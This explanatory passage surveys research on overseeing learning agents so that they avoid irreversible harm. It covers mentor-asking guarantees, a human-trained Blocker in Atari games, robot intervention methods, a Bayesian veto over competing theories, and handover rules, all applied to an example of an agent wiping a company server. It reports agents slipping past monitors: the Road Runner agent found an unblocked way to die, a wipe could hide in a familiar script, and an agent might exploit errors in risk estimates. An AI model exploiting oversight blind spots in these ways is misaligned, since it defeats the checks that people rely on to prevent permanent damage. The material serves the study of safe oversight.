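Step 2 limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and step 3 limits how much each one can raise the risk of catastrophe. If L is 1 and the agent makes 200 mistakes but never borrows advice from more than 0.0001 away, the mistakes add at most 2 percentage points to that risk.

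The agent doesn't need to know L, but both parts are necessary. Without local generalization, the problem is unsolvable even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. A reviewer whose decisions each have a 99.9999% chance of being safe has only a 37% chance of making a million decisions without an unsafe one, yet an agent that matches this reviewer meets the theorem's standard. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

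### Changes that outlast the round

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe can succeed without doing anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also require the agent to earn rewards. It acts in a Markov decision process where its actions determine what comes next, there is no way back from some states, and nobody resets it.

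One definition of success compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. Some earlier definitions look only at the states the agent reached. By that standard, an agent that wiped a company's server and then managed the empty disks perfectly would have made no lasting error.

The central step of the proof links the two goals by showing that the agent's shortfall in reward over T rounds is at most (T + 1) × R, where R is the total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's. As R approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per round. If the mentor's rule meets the same conditions and local generalization holds for the way actions change the state, the agent therefore performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

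The share of rounds with questions shrinks slowly as the number of rounds, T, grows. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on questions grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, over a million rounds the bound allows questions in about 3% of rounds for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. Describing an agent's situation on a company network would probably take more than 100 numbers.

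Plaut and colleagues say that the bound is barely better than constant asking when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm requires perfect measurements of distance, full knowledge of the current state and a known family of rules for the mentor. They expect that existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

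### Human blocking in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had already tried supervision of this kind on video games. A person watched a learning agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. It took over for the rest of training and blocked any action that scored above a threshold. They recommend starting with a very low threshold, so that the Blocker blocks too much, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task.

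The catastrophe was entering a zone at the bottom of the screen in *Pong* and shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*. The agent learned both games without a catastrophe. In *Pong*, the same Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

Without blocking, agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, this was because the agents forgot the danger. After an agent had avoided the zone for a while, its estimated chance of entering it could drift back up to 30%, and it had to relearn the danger by experiencing it.

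*Road Runner* was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker seemed to work until, after 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably seen too few similar examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels. The agent still died 100 times per million frames, down from 2,000 before the correction and 5,000 without oversight.

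A person could avert all these catastrophes at the last moment. In *Pong*, the error that loses a point may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need real skill at the game to block it.

Labor was the other obstacle. The time a person must watch is

seconds per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed.

In *Pong*, people spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, a catastrophe was attempted once every 166 observations, and training the Blocker required 120 examples, so the oversight took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and training a Blocker on it would have taken about 110 days. People must watch a safer agent for longer to collect enough examples. If one in 100,000 of the company's actions is a violation and each review takes five minutes, collecting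 120 real violations would take a million hours, so the company has to stage them.

Later robotics research has tried to get more from each intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should take over, while RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty that the robot learns from. Most such systems still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* assigns these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

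Other systems let the robot ask for help. *UniIntervene* (2026) observes that these robots typically ask when a safety violation or final failure occurs, which is too late if the failure is permanent. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot instead predicts how well it would do alone and with help, and asks only when help is likely to improve the outcome.

### A veto for every plausible theory

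Some dangers can be foreseen without the expense of a mentor. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of competing theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the right one. Acting on the highest risk that any theory predicts avoids this problem, because the true risk cannot be higher than that prediction.

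Some theories may be more credible than others, so the method gives each one a prior weight and updates that weight by Bayes' rule. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all likelier ones. The system rejects an action if the probability of harm under any plausible theory is above a chosen limit.

For the storage server, suppose the data so far support these weights:

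| Theory | Weight | Probability that the wipe destroys the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Backups are complete | 90% | 0.1% |
| Backups skip large files | 9% | 20% |
| Backups stopped last year | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average risk is 2.8%, so a company with a 5% limit that relied on the average would allow the wipe. With α = 5%, the theory about large files counts as plausible, because 9/99 is about 9%. The estimated risk is then 20%, so the system rejects the wipe. If α is below 1%, the last theory also counts as plausible, and the estimate rises to 90%.

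Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the plausible theories is at least as high as the true risk, for every action and at all times. This requires

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

The true theory must therefore be on the list and start with a weight above zero. The list may be infinite but must be countable. The data need not be independent. If they are, and all the theories make different predictions, a simpler rule works once there is enough data, though nobody knows in advance how much is enough. The rule is to use the prediction of the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm.

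The main objection is that a rule cautious enough for the guarantee to hold may block nearly everything. If the true theory had a prior weight of one in a million and the developer wants 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million, so even theories that almost nobody would take seriously can block an action. More data may not help, because some theories that wrongly predict harm may fit any amount of data. Bengio and colleagues put this problem first in their list of open problems.

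In their own experiment, an agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories, so 95% confidence would require α below about 0.005%. With α near zero, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the system performed about as well as the plain weighted average. For actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually led to risk estimates that were too low.

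The list of theories is the other weak point. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because the prior has to contain the truth or something close to it, and because the weights are often too hard to compute. If nobody has considered that a backup might fail, no theory on the list will include that risk, so that risk won't block the wipe. Bengio and colleagues also haven't fully worked out how to define "harm" so that a program can assign probabilities to it, and they warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

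### A long record and an unfamiliar task

These methods would treat the agent with 25,000 clean actions very differently.

SafeMDP would block the wipe if the contracts were unrecoverable in its model. If the model wrongly included a backup, SafeMDP would treat the wipe as reversible and could allow it. A Blocker trained on document edits might do no better than the early Blocker in *Road Runner*, because its training data contains nothing like a disk wipe.

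The 2025 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would ask the mentor before the wipe, provided its distance measure places the wipe far from anything the mentor has approved. It asks less often over time because fewer situations are new, and a long clean record does not loosen its limit. The limit has to be stricter in longer deployments. The algorithm may reuse the mentor's advice only within a distance of T raised to the power −1/(n + 1), which for n = 2 is 0.1 when T is 1,000 actions and 0.01 when T is a million. The company, by contrast, loosened θ for every kind of action at once.

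Asking a person before an irreversible action helps only if that person knows more than the agent. A reviewer who mistakenly believes a server is empty will approve wiping it.

If nobody is available to ask, Liaw and Plaut have the agent act within a trusted distance of familiar inputs and abstain elsewhere. Within that distance, it keeps acting until the evidence shows harm, which is tolerable because errors there are limited. Outside it, the agent would leave the server alone and never find out whether the wipe was safe, because abstaining provides no information.

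In practice, avoiding irreversible mistakes depends on recognizing that a task is unfamiliar. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. It tested agents in 19 simulated environments, on tasks that differed from the ones they had mastered in training. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

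The researchers also propose a rehearsal that a company could copy. They train a deliberately weak agent on a small part of the tasks, have the full agent act as the expert, and choose the handover rule that works best for this pair. To decide how weak to make the weak agent, they need to know roughly how badly the full agent does on unfamiliar tasks.

The company could apply its record separately to each kind of task. Invoices would keep θ = 0.45, server maintenance would start at 0.20, and wipes would need approval at any score. It would then need a detector to notice new kinds of task. Suppose ten of the agent's 10,000 weekly actions are unfamiliar, the detector misses 5% of those, and one in ten of the missed ones does permanent harm. The company would suffer a permanent loss about every 20 weeks. To reduce that to one loss every ten years, it would need a detector that misses only about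 0.2% of unfamiliar actions. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to test the detector on about 1,500 unfamiliar tasks without a miss.

Even a detector that passed might miss the wipe if a colleague had just added it to a script called "monthly clean-up" that the agent had run 40 times. By most measures of distance from past tasks, running that script would be one of the most familiar tasks on record.
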